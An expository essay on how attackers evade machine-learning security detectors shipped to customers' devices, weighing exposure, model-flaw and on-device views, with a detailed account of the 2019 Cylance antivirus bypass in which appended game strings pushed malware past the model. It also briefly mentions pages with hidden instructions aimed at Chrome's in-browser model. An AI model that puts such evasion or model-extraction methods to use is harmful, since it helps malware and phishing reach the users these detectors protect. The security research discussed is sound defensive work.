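# On-device model exposure and the bypassing of commercial security detectors

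## How a detector reaches a verdict and what an attacker can learn about it

A machine-learning detector judges whether a file, web page, message or image is harmful, using a model fitted to harmful and harmless examples. Antivirus programs, browsers and mail services use such detectors to catch threats that no analyst has listed yet. Some vendors run the model on their own servers. Others ship it to the customer's computer or phone, where it can work offline but anyone who owns the device can take it apart. Researchers have bypassed or broken three well-known products that ship their models: Cylance's antivirus program, the phishing classifier in Google's Chrome browser, and NeuralHash, Apple's on-device image-matching system. Whether shipping the model explains all three failures depends on what an outsider gains from having it and how much of that they could have learned anyway.

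### From features to a verdict

A detector's model works only on features that a separate piece of code extracts from the file or page. A feature is any property that the code can write down as a number, such as the length of a web address or whether a program carries a digital signature. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset covering more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files, describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size and how random its bytes look, as well as numbers covering 76 strings and string patterns and the errors and warnings produced when software tries to parse the file.

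Extraction discards most of the file, and what it keeps may not include what makes the file harmful. Phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, often have longer addresses than honest pages, so several detectors use address length as a feature. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, point out that a phisher can use a shorter address. The page is still fraudulent, but its address length now looks more like that of an honest page. Every bypass (or evasion) exploits this mismatch between what the detector measures and what makes an input harmful. The attacker alters a harmful input so that the detector passes it but it still does its harm.

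The model turns the features into a single number, the score. In the simplest case, a linear model, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the features, w₁ to w_d the weights, and b a starting value. The weights and the starting value are the model's parameters, which training adjusts until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. Logistic regression, a common variant, passes the sum t through the curve 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can be read like a probability. Joyce and colleagues use 500 decision trees, which are less transparent, but the trees' outputs also add up to one number per file. To reach a verdict, the detector blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest.

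A harmless input that the detector blocks is a false positive, and a harmful one that it passes is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The detector that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of the malicious files in their test set when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless files raised an alarm. At that rate, a computer holding 200,000 harmless files would produce 2,000 false alarms, and they note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Vendors therefore have to set the threshold high, which helps attackers because they only need to get a harmful file's score just below the threshold, not make the file look harmless.

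A detector can miss a malicious file without anyone having attacked its model. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged when the files were first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with all of them. A month or more later, enough products flagged the files for them to count as malicious. Given one malicious and one harmless file at random, the new detector rated the harmless one as more likely to be malicious about 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test set, and 4.6% of the time when the malicious file came from this evasive group. How many of the 6,315 came from people who had studied a detector is unknown, and some may simply have been new, so a missed file is weak evidence that a vendor exposed anything.

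### Device, server or both

Extraction, scoring and the comparison with the threshold can each run in a different place. In a fully on-device design, all three run on the customer's machine. With cloud scoring, the model runs on the vendor's servers and the device receives only the result. Other designs split the work between the two, as Chrome's newer scam warnings do. According to Google, a language model on the user's computer, Gemini Nano, reads a suspicious page and extracts signals such as the page's intent, and Google's Safe Browsing service then gives the final verdict. The Hacker News (2025) reported this arrangement as new in Chrome 137, in May 2025.

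What an attacker can submit depends on whether the device or the server extracts the features. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of query, a query being an input submitted to see the answer. In a direct query, the attacker chooses the feature values and submits them. In an indirect query, the attacker submits a file or a text, and the vendor's code extracts the features. If the device extracts the features and the server only scores them, an attacker who controls the device may be able to send any numbers, including combinations that no real file would have. If the server extracts the features, the attacker has to build a real file for every query. Real files are awkward to work with because adding a paragraph of text, for example, changes a file's size and its byte counts at the same time.

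### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

Researchers usually sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture (its type and layout) and the settings its makers chose before training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or know which features the detector uses. Vassilev and colleagues consider knowledge of the features important in cybersecurity, where systems extract features before running the model.

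Someone who copies a model off a device has every parameter but usually none of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues list this combination among their gray-box examples, but the missing data hardly matter for evasion. The architecture and parameters are enough to compute the score of any input, and the NIST account of white-box evasion requires nothing more. For a shipped detector, it is therefore more useful to define "white-box" as the attacker knowing the whole model, with or without its training data.

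Apruzzese and Subrahmanian use another scale, the share of the detector's features that the attacker knows, from 0% (black-box) to 100% (white-box). An attacker who knows every feature but none of the weights therefore counts as white-box. This seems too coarse for judging a product, because a vendor can reveal the features while keeping the weights secret.

### What a product can give away

The access levels describe an attacker, and the corresponding property of a product is its exposure, meaning anything it lets outsiders learn about its detector. Exposure consists of access to the detector's parameters, features, and scores, and the chance to test inputs without limit and unobserved.

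Parameters are the most complete of these. Anyone who has them can compute scores at will and work out which changes to a harmful file would lower its score fastest. But a weight of −3 on the 412th number is of little use to someone who doesn't know which feature that number measures. An attacker who knows only the features has a list of things to try but doesn't know how much each would affect the score. Exact scores provide that information, because they show whether a change helped, and by how much, even when the verdict stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker gets the scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker gets only the final label.

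An attacker can query a detector on their own machine without limit and without being observed, an advantage that is easy to overlook because it requires no secret. A vendor that scores inputs on its own servers can count queries, charge for them, slow them down and look for suspicious runs of similar files. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences against copying a model, but warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. A vendor whose detector runs offline on the customer's machine has none of these defences. The attacker can disconnect the machine and test a million variants, and the vendor learns of it only when the finished file turns up. Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, add that queries are the least of the attacker's advantages on a client machine, since the attacker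 can also watch the detector run and analyse its code.

Unobserved testing helps an attacker more when an attack takes many queries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, simulated a spammer who sends messages to a test account and observes only which ones the filter blocks. Choosing among 23,000 dictionary words, the simulated spammer needed a median of 261,000 queries against one type of filter and 119,000 against another. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. A mail provider might well notice an account that receives a quarter of a million variations on one advertisement, but nobody would notice the same search run on the spammer's own computer. Lowd and Meek did not design their method to use few queries, however, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. With so few queries, a vendor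 monitoring its server has much less evidence of an attack.

### An invented detector with twenty features

A small, invented example makes the differences easier to see. A detector scores files on 20 yes/no features, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Every file starts at 2 points, and the detector blocks any file that scores 10 or more. The attacker knows what the 20 features are, can switch each one on or off freely, and has a harmful file with four of them, worth 6, 5, 4 and 3 points. With the starting 2 points, the file scores 20. Among the 16 features it lacks, the largest deduction is 4 points.

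An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to query the detector to learn them. The file must score below 10 to pass, so the attacker can remove the features worth 6 and 5 points, which lowers the score to 9.

If the product instead hides its weights but reveals exact scores, 21 queries are enough. The first query submits a file with all 20 features off, which gives the starting value of 2. Each of the other 20 submits a file with a single feature on, and its score minus the starting value is that feature's weight. Unless the attacker already knows something about the weights, fewer queries are not enough, because finding 21 unknown numbers requires 21 equations. Tramèr and colleagues give the general result that, for logistic regression with d features, d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient once the attacker has undone the squeezing curve. The models they trained took 41 queries on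 average and 113 at most.

An attacker who sees only verdicts learns much less, at least at first. Removing the 6-point feature from the harmful file leaves 14 points. Removing the 3-point feature leaves 17, and adding the absent feature that lowers the score most leaves 16. The detector still blocks the file after each of the 20 single changes, so all 21 queries, including the original, return the same verdict. To learn about a particular feature from verdicts, the attacker needs two inputs that differ only in that feature and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, and it shows only whether the feature's weight is positive or negative. For some features no such pair exists. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every detector as the number of features grows.

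With only 20 features, an attacker could use brute force and try all 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. At a tenth of a second per answer, about what Tramèr and colleagues measured at Amazon's prediction service, this would take around 29 hours. A vendor running the detector on its own server would therefore have about a day to notice the queries. Brute force is infeasible with 2,568 features.

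But most attackers want only to get past the detector, not to learn its weights. Lowd and Meek show that for this same kind of detector, an attacker who sees only verdicts can find a passing input with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker must start with one input that the detector blocks and one that it passes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. In the spam trials, the result was within 17% of the minimum more than half the time and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never found a first sign witness (16.3% against one filter and 27.6% against the other). Hiding the scores therefore makes the weights harder to learn but may still leave a bypass practical.

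Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy their own linear models from verdicts alone, fifty times as many as with scores. The simple arithmetic for linear models does not apply to every model. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took them 11,125 score queries to copy almost perfectly. Vassilev and colleagues cite later proofs that exact copying through queries is impossible in general, and that even making a copy that behaves the same can be computationally infeasible. A vendor that ships the parameters of such a model gives attackers information they might never recover through queries alone.

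Cylance's antivirus scored files on the customer's own computer, and the researchers who bypassed it found what Vassilev and colleagues class as a universal evasion. Chrome's phishing classifier shipped inside the browser. Liang and colleagues recovered most of its scoring rules from the browser, then got all 100 of their test pages past the classifier. Apple's NeuralHash fits the scheme less well because it computes a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. After one person extracted the model from Apple's software and published it, others broke it by producing collisions, which are pairs of visibly different images with the same code.

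## Three views on whether the model should leave the vendor

Nobody disputes that the people who beat Cylance, Chrome and NeuralHash had the detector on their own machines. The three views differ on how much this helped them and what a vendor should do about it. The exposure view is that shipping the detector made the attacks possible. The flaw view is that the fault lies in the model, and that outsiders would eventually have found it wherever the model ran. The device view is that a detector belongs on the customer's phone or computer, even though attackers can study it there, because it can protect the user in ways a server cannot.

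The exposure and flaw views are competing explanations of the failures. The device view is about what to build, so someone could believe that exposure caused every known bypass and, without contradiction, still want the detector on the phone.

### Exposure as the enabler

Liang and colleagues, who bypassed Chrome's phishing classifier, make the fullest case for the exposure view. Slightly tidied, it goes like this:

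1. The success of an evasion attack depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the detector, and knowing its features helps most.
2. An attacker learns more by taking a detector apart than by querying it.
3. Anyone can take apart a detector that runs on their own machine.
4. An input that gets past one copy of the detector gets past every copy.
5. Therefore, a vendor that ships its detector gives attackers the means to bypass it for all its customers.

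Premise 4 makes a bypass more serious, but it applies to servers as well as devices, because a page that evades a server's model evades it for every user. Liang and colleagues take premise 1's point about features from a study of PDFRATE, an online service that detects malicious PDF files. This is a problem for the argument, because the attackers in that study never had the model. They deduced a few of its features, trained a similar classifier on public data and then got past the original.

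Reading a model can also undo other defences, which further supports the exposure view. Researchers had proposed retraining a detector against the attacker's predicted next move, combining several detectors, and spreading the weights evenly so that an attacker has to change many features instead of a few. Liang and colleagues object that all of these assume the vendor can keep the model confidential or update it in time. An attacker who can read the current model can build an input to evade it, whatever the vendor predicted. Combining detectors adds work without requiring a different method, and even weights only increase the number of features to change. If this is right, a vendor that ships its model also loses some of the benefit of defences that might have worked on a server.

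Google's developers expected attacks on the Chrome classifier to be limited or expensive. They reasoned that a phisher who changed a page to get it past the classifier would make it look less like the site it imitated. Liang and colleagues answer that an attacker who knows the classifier's features can change ones that visitors won't notice. Google's expectation may have been reasonable for an attacker who didn't know the features.

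Microsoft's version of the argument needs fewer assumptions. Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who worked on the company's Windows Defender antivirus, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. They listed one advantage of running a model on the customer's machine, that it protects a disconnected computer, and one drawback, "silent adversarial brute force attacks", in which attackers test the model unobserved. These attacks take no reverse engineering, so they would work even against a perfectly encrypted model as long as the product gave verdicts offline.

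A Microsoft blog post argues that cloud scoring forces attackers either to give up testing or to test against the cloud, where the company can observe them and react. Trend Micro's *New Research Reveals How Adversarial Attacks Can Subvert Machine Learning Systems* warns that a criminal can use a free trial tool with a local model to probe a detector. A vendor that catches someone probing its cloud service can return fake results or close the account. Both companies sell the cloud protection they recommend, but readers can accept the point about unobserved testing without trusting either company.

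Recent advice on AI models in general is similar. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that models running on customers' equipment sit in "potentially hostile environments", where attackers may have physical access to the device and local access to the model. If the device is disconnected, the vendor can't count on updating the model's policies or revoking it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* tells developers to store model weights on secure servers rather than local devices. But RAND is concerned with theft, and Microsoft mostly with theft and tampering. Since an attacker can copy a model without fooling it, this advice supports premise 3 more than the conclusion.

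More relevant evidence comes from *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on attacking and defending on-device models. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to fool the model, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences aimed to protect the developer's intellectual property. A supporter of the exposure view could fairly conclude that vendors have no tested way to make a shipped detector hard to fool. However, the gap may partly reflect what the review covered, since general research on making models robust need not mention devices.

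Calling exposure an "enabler" could mean that the attacks would not have happened without it, or only that it reduced the effort or time they took or made them harder to notice. Liang and colleagues hold only the second, weaker claim, since they grant that querying a server is in many cases enough to launch an evasion attack. The Microsoft researchers seem to hold the same view. In the abstract of their 2018 Black Hat talk, *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, they acknowledge that researchers had completely changed the predictions of malware classifiers with access only to the output labels.

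Parikh and colleagues also described attackers who guessed the major features of Microsoft's cloud models from the outside, including traffic and digital certificates. The attackers sent fake traffic to earn a good reputation for a certificate. They were trying to corrupt Microsoft's training data, which is different from evading a finished model. Microsoft noticed because an unusually high share of traffic was going unclassified, and it built additional models with other features that filtered out the fake traffic. The episode counts against the strong claim, because the attackers didn't need the model, but it supports the weak one, because they had to work through Microsoft's servers and left traces there.

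If the exposure view is correct, each known break should include a step that relied on the parameters, features, scores or unobserved testing, and that attackers could not have replaced with a modest number of queries. Attackers should bypass server-side detectors less often, or only after more queries and at a greater risk of discovery. Hiding a model or moving it to a server should also make later bypasses measurably harder. One good bypass of a detector that exposed almost nothing would refute the strong claim. Testing the weak claim requires a comparison of attackers' effort, which is harder to obtain.

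### The flaw in the model

Two weeks after researchers published the Cylance bypass, Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder drew a different lesson from it in the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning to users and vendors. They wrote that the product relied too heavily on specific details of a file, a common weakness in machine learning. Because the flaw belonged to such a broad class, they did "not expect an easy solution". Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem, but Spring and Householder thought the features left in the model almost certainly still gave attackers enough room to bypass it.

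They based this on an analogy with neural networks that recognise faces or guide self-driving cars, which researchers had already deceived. Cylance's model was also a neural network. They acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers more than the structure of images does. It might, because changing a few bytes may stop a program from running, whereas an image can survive a few altered pixels. The CERT Coordination Center still told developers that machine learning "will remain vulnerable to attacker manipulation" and that they should keep their signatures, rules and other traditional methods alongside it, but it did not advise them to hide the model.

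The same warning also fits the exposure view. Spring and Householder expected that the method used to find and recover Cylance's features would probably work on other vendors' products too. They were predicting a widespread flaw, but also what people can do with a product they have in hand.

Support for the flaw view dates back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose 1883 article *La Cryptographie militaire* sets out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders will use indefinitely. The second is that the system must not require secrecy ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without harm. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should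 treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. By secrecy he meant keeping the material part of a system secret, such as its tables, codebooks and machines, and not the key. An army that has to keep its codebook secret can hardly give it to anyone but the commanders-in-chief. If too many people carry it, the enemy may capture it in any engagement, even if nobody betrays it. The same reasoning applies easily to software. Chrome had over a billion users when Liang and colleagues studied its classifier, so far more people had a copy of the classifier than ever carried any codebook.

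*La Cryptographie militaire* also addresses the objection that delay may be all a defender needs. Some authorities of the time held that a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours, since wartime orders are soon out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, as when the commander of a besieged city writes to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has deciphered one message can also immediately read every other message in the same key. Similarly, a bypass may take a long time to find, but reusing it against the next customer takes almost no effort.

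Put as premises, the flaw view is:

1. A detector that relies on features an attacker can change while the harm remains has a flaw, whether or not anyone has found it.
2. Current machine-learning methods produce detectors with many such features, and removing some of them leaves others.
3. A vendor can't keep a widely distributed detector secret for long, and capable outsiders can often find flaws in one that they have never seen from the inside.
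4. Therefore secrecy only delays discovery, and a vendor should assume that attackers know the detector, back it up with other protections and let outsiders test it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend premise 1. They write that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, "not the specific attack found". They concede that if a designer takes every good security measure and also keeps the design private, attackers may well have a harder time, because they first have to work out how the system operates. They object to making secrecy the main protection, which they consider risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst. They do not ask for every detail to be public. On this reading, a vendor may hide its weights as long as it would not be helpless if they leaked.

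Machine learning researchers have adopted the principle for their own tests. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), it is unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, "even in black-box threat models", though a limited amount of secret information can be acceptable. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples of premise 3. An insider could leak the model, or someone with access to a device could recover it by reverse-engineering the software. A closed design makes an attack harder, but an attacker who adapts can get around it. The same paper describes a related problem called gradient masking. A model's gradients show which changes to an input would move its score fastest. Some training methods produce a model whose gradients no longer help an attacker, but inputs that fool it still exist, and the attacker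 may be able to find them by working on a different model.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) found collisions in NeuralHash with a method that required no knowledge of its design. They conclude that vendors should publish both the design of perceptual hashes and the way they test them, partly because secrecy prevents anyone from checking a vendor's figures. The European Commission, for example, has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used perceptual hash, wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to a 2019 report by the function's co-creator, which doesn't explain how he arrived at it. They also agree in part with the exposure view, because they think building a hash that resists attackers who know its design is a much harder open problem than building one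 that resists attackers who don't, and that a vendor that scans images on users' devices cannot keep the design secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits detectors imperfectly because it relies on a secret key while the rest of the system is public, and it is not obvious what a detector's key would be. A cipher's key is short, and the correspondents can change it when they like. If a detector's key is its parameters, the principle lets a vendor hide them, and a vendor that ships its model has given the key to every customer. If the parameters are part of the public system, the detector has no key and must stay secure even when attackers know everything about it. The parameters seem more like Kerckhoffs's codebook than his key, because they form a large table that is the same for every customer and that the vendor can replace only by retraining the model and shipping it again.

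*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes adding a secret component to the classifier to serve as the missing key. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data and may see the output for any input, but has no direct access to the secret component. The proposal explicitly excludes white-box attackers. A vendor that used it on customers' devices would therefore still have to hide the secret component from an attacker who has the device.

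*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) also makes a theoretical case against Kerckhoffs's principle. It points out that modern cryptography no longer assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power but still assumes an "omnipotent programmer", who will surely find any algorithm that breaks the system. Real attackers have limited ingenuity and must probe a system to find its weaknesses. The system might become somewhat more secure by adapting to the methods those probes reveal. This only works if the vendor receives the probes, which is an argument for keeping the detector on a server.

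A measure that "only delays discovery" can therefore still protect a vendor, depending on how long a bypass takes to find compared with how long it keeps working. If a vendor replaces its model every week and an attacker needs two weeks to find a way past it, the delay is enough protection, but if the old bypass still works on the new model, the delay helps very little. Cylance described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining, and the CERT Coordination Center saw the general vulnerability of machine learning as the likely reason for that statement.

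If the flaw view is right, outsiders will bypass detectors they have never had a copy of, they will bypass patched detectors again by varying the old method, and a bypass of one vendor's product will have counterparts in competing products. It would be evidence against this view if a detector kept on a server, but built like the bypassed ones, resisted capable and persistent attackers for years.

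### The case for the device

Apple openly accepted exposure in its August 2021 plan to detect known child sexual abuse images among photos uploaded to iCloud. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) presents the on-device part of the system as a safeguard for users. The aim was a system in which "a user need not trust Apple". Apple would ship the same software and the same encrypted database of image hashes to every user, so it could not single anyone out for a different version. Security researchers could inspect the code to confirm that it compared photos with that database and nothing else. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the database, which users could compare with the one on their phone. Apple would learn nothing about an account's photos until the account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches.

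On this account, the same access that lets an attacker extract an on-device model also lets an outsider check the vendor's promises, and a server gives neither of them that access. Google instead argues that a model on the device can see scams that its crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) miss. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so many disappear before the crawlers reach them. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and keep the scam for real visitors. A model in the browser sees the page when the user does and in the same form. Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* adds that this protects people even against scams nobody has seen before.

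The two companies' reasons combine into one argument:

1. Some harmful material appears only on the user's device, or exists too briefly for a vendor to find it any other way.
2. Sending everything on the device to a server for judgement costs privacy and time, and is impossible offline.
3. Outsiders can inspect software on a device, but not software on a server.
4. A vendor can limit the damage from exposure with safeguards elsewhere in the system.
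5. Therefore the detector, or at least the part that reads private material, belongs on the device.

People who are not defending a product also support Premise 2. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list latency, bandwidth and privacy among the reasons developers run models on devices, and note that rules in healthcare and finance often restrict sending sensitive data to outside servers. Microsoft, in the same guidance that warns of hostile environments, lists cost, latency, data sovereignty and offline operation as reasons to choose local models.

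Google's observation about short-lived pages shows that something on the device has to examine the page, but not that the model has to run there. The browser could send the page's contents to a model on Google's servers and get an answer well within ten minutes. If anything rules this out, it is the loss of privacy from uploading the pages people visit (premise 2). Google's argument therefore depends on privacy nearly as much as Apple's does.

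However, Apple also met the most resistance over privacy. Academics, companies and campaign groups criticised scanning on people's own devices as a tool of mass surveillance that governments could extend from abuse images to political dissent, and Apple withdrew its plan, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel would consider such scanning "highly problematic" even with an accurate hash. Running a detector on the device keeps data private only if the results also stay there, or if the user has agreed to send them. Bawa and colleagues report that Google extracts signals with an on-device model and sends them only for users who have turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection.

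Inspection also has limits. Researchers could have inspected Apple's matching code but not the steps that ran on its servers. The database was encrypted, and confirming that it was built only from hashes supplied by child-safety organisations would have required an auditor to work with Apple in a secure room.

Those steps were the safeguard that premise 4 calls for. Apple anticipated that someone might alter an innocent image to match an entry in the database. Once an account passed the threshold, its matched images would therefore go through a second, independent perceptual hash on the server and then to a human reviewer, who would see that they were harmless. These checks are a serious defense against collisions, but they don't address evasion. None of Apple's seven security and privacy requirements for the system concerns a user who alters an illegal image so that it no longer matches.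 If the phone doesn't detect a match, the image never reaches the second hash or the reviewer.

The risk of exposing a model also depends on what a successful attack achieves. The same document describes a separate detector in Apple's Messages app, which warns children before they view or send sexually explicit images and sends no reports to Apple. An attacker who triggered a false alarm would cause a needless warning. If a child under 13 went ahead anyway, the parents might be notified, but they could look at the picture and see that nothing was wrong. Because an attacker would gain so little from a false alarm, Apple could reasonably argue that shipping the model carried a small risk. The argument is weaker for antivirus software, where a single missed file can compromise a computer.

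In practice, supporters of the device view keep part of the system to themselves. Apple kept the second hash and the human reviewers on its side, and Google's servers make the final decision on a suspected scam. Bawa and colleagues also say that Google is looking into ways scammers might get around the model in the browser, including pages that contain hidden instructions for it and pages that hold back the scam until the check is over. Supporters can accept that exposure helps attackers. They predict only that a detector which sees more, sooner and with less loss of privacy will protect people better overall, even after some attackers have learned to get past it.

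### Four questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

1. What did exposure contribute in the known cases? That researchers had the model doesn't show that they needed it. For each of Cylance, Chrome and NeuralHash, the answer depends on whether they used the parameters, the features, the scores or unobserved testing, and on whether queries to a server could have taken them to the same place.

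2. Do outsiders succeed without exposure? Bypasses of detectors that never left the vendor count for the flaw view, and the number of queries they took shows how much protection the server gave. A shortage of such cases would be weaker evidence than it looks, since researchers tend to study the products they can get hold of.

3. Can a vendor hide its scores, or a model that it ships? If score suppression or model obfuscation works, vendors could keep most of the benefits of the device without most of the exposure. Neither one stops an attacker from testing files offline against the verdict alone, which is the attack that worried Microsoft's researchers.

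4. Is cloud scoring worth its costs? If attackers do almost as well against a server, its customers pay in delay, lost offline cover and privacy for very little. If a server makes attacks much slower or easier to notice, the price may be fair for malware and still too high for private photographs.

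## What the shipped model gave the researchers who bypassed Cylance

Cylance ran its detector on the customer's computer so that the product would work without a connection. According to a Cylance datasheet (2017), its antivirus program, CylancePROTECT, used mathematical models to classify files locally, "independent of a cloud or signatures". Signatures are patterns that identify known malware, and antivirus programs that use them need constant updates. Cylance's model worked without such updates, so it could also protect computers on isolated networks, where cloud scoring is impossible.

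The design also made the product easy to study. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber, wanted to find out whether a product that relied almost entirely on machine learning would hold up against a determined attacker. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said they chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but found it harder. The analysis, the bypass and the write-up together took about a week.

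### What the researchers found in the product

Ashkenazy and Zini first needed to see how the product rated a file, and they found the scores in its detailed log. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes their first test, on a copy of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz with one byte changed. Cylance caught the file and scored it −852. The researchers then tried other files and worked out that the scale ran from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless.

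The researchers then reverse-engineered the program, with some help from Cylance's patents and public talks. Cylance had obfuscated the code and encrypted the model, but the researchers could still follow the code, and it contained the decryption key. They didn't need the key to get scores, because they could make the product's own scoring code rate any file they chose. For the altered Mimikatz, it returned −0.852764, which is the log's figure expressed on a scale from −1 to 1.

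The code turned each file into 7,000 features by comparing its properties with stored lists. For example, it sorted a file's timestamp into one of 3,523 date ranges, each of which raised or lowered particular features. Three tables, with nearly 1.86 million weights in total, then reduced the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, those to another 256, and those to a single score.

Most of the features looked hard to change without rebuilding the malicious program. The exception was a large group that depended on text strings, the readable sequences of characters inside a program, such as messages and names. An attacker can add strings to a program without affecting what it does. However, the model stored its list of strings only as hashes, short codes that do not reveal the original text, so the researchers did not know which strings mattered.

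The clue came from a second component, which compared each file with a few dozen groups of known programs after the main model had scored it. If the match was close enough, this component could overrule the score. It worked as a list of exceptions, some always allowed (a whitelist) and some always blocked. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that Cylance had added it in a hurry to deal with wrong verdicts. But the company valued the idea enough to patent such a mechanism, in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wallace and Wolff, 2019).

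Disguising malware as a whitelisted program seemed impractical, because the comparison used thousands of features. But each entry on the whitelist was named, and one had the name of a popular online game. The researchers reasoned that Cylance might have retrained the main model after whitelisting the game, and that this might have left the model biased towards the game's strings. They bought the game and added all the text from its main program to the altered Mimikatz, without changing the malicious code. This raised the score from −852 to +999.

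Other accounts blame the whitelist itself. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which summarises an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, attributes the bypass to the second component overruling the first. Ashkenazy seemed to say something similar in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), where he called the extra weight given to whitelisted programs the real problem. The scores fit the researchers' written account better. The WannaCry ransomware's score rose from −1000 to only 545, and some files' scores rose a good deal but stayed on the malicious side. A whitelist match would more likely have cleared a file outright, while one would expect graded results if the added strings were shifting the main model's score. The researchers learned where to look from the whitelist,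 and it may have led to the retraining that caused the bias, but they didn't have to trigger it to bypass the detector.

### How often the bypass worked

The researchers repeated the test on the ten most common malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. All ten got past Cylance. They then tried 384 malicious files from online collections, for which the published success rates differ.

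Vice reported that about 84% of the 384 files passed and that the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gave the rate as over 83%. Both figures fit a count of 321 or 322 files. When the researchers added the same text several times, 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) passed, which must be the "close to 90%" in Skylight Cyber's summary. The 85% in the CERT Coordination Center's public warning looks like a rounded version of the first result. The reported rates therefore describe one experiment with two versions of the attack.

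Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that attempts to create a bypass succeeded 50% of the time in the company's internal tests. Chance can't explain the gap between that rate and 84%, since the margin of error for a random sample of 384 files is only about four percentage points. Cylance may have used different malware, a different version or settings of the product, or a stricter definition of success, but the warning doesn't give enough detail to tell. According to the warning, the effort would be low for an attacker at either rate. Someone whose bypass fails on one malicious file can try it on another.

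The company also objected to the word "universal". BlackBerry Cylance (2019), as the firm was called after BlackBerry bought it, described a technique that got past one of its anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Taken literally, the objection is right, because at least 44 of the 384 files were still caught. But the researchers used "universal" to mean that one addition worked on almost any malicious file. They wrote that they had previously always been able to get a given file past a given antivirus product, but that each file had needed its own changes, which took time and expertise. They had also run some of the modified malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, to see whether another part of the product would detect the files' behavior, and nothing stopped them.

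### The fix and the product since

Ashkenazy and Zini published on 18 July without telling Cylance first, because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this completely irresponsible. The two researchers did withhold the name of the game and the list of strings until September.

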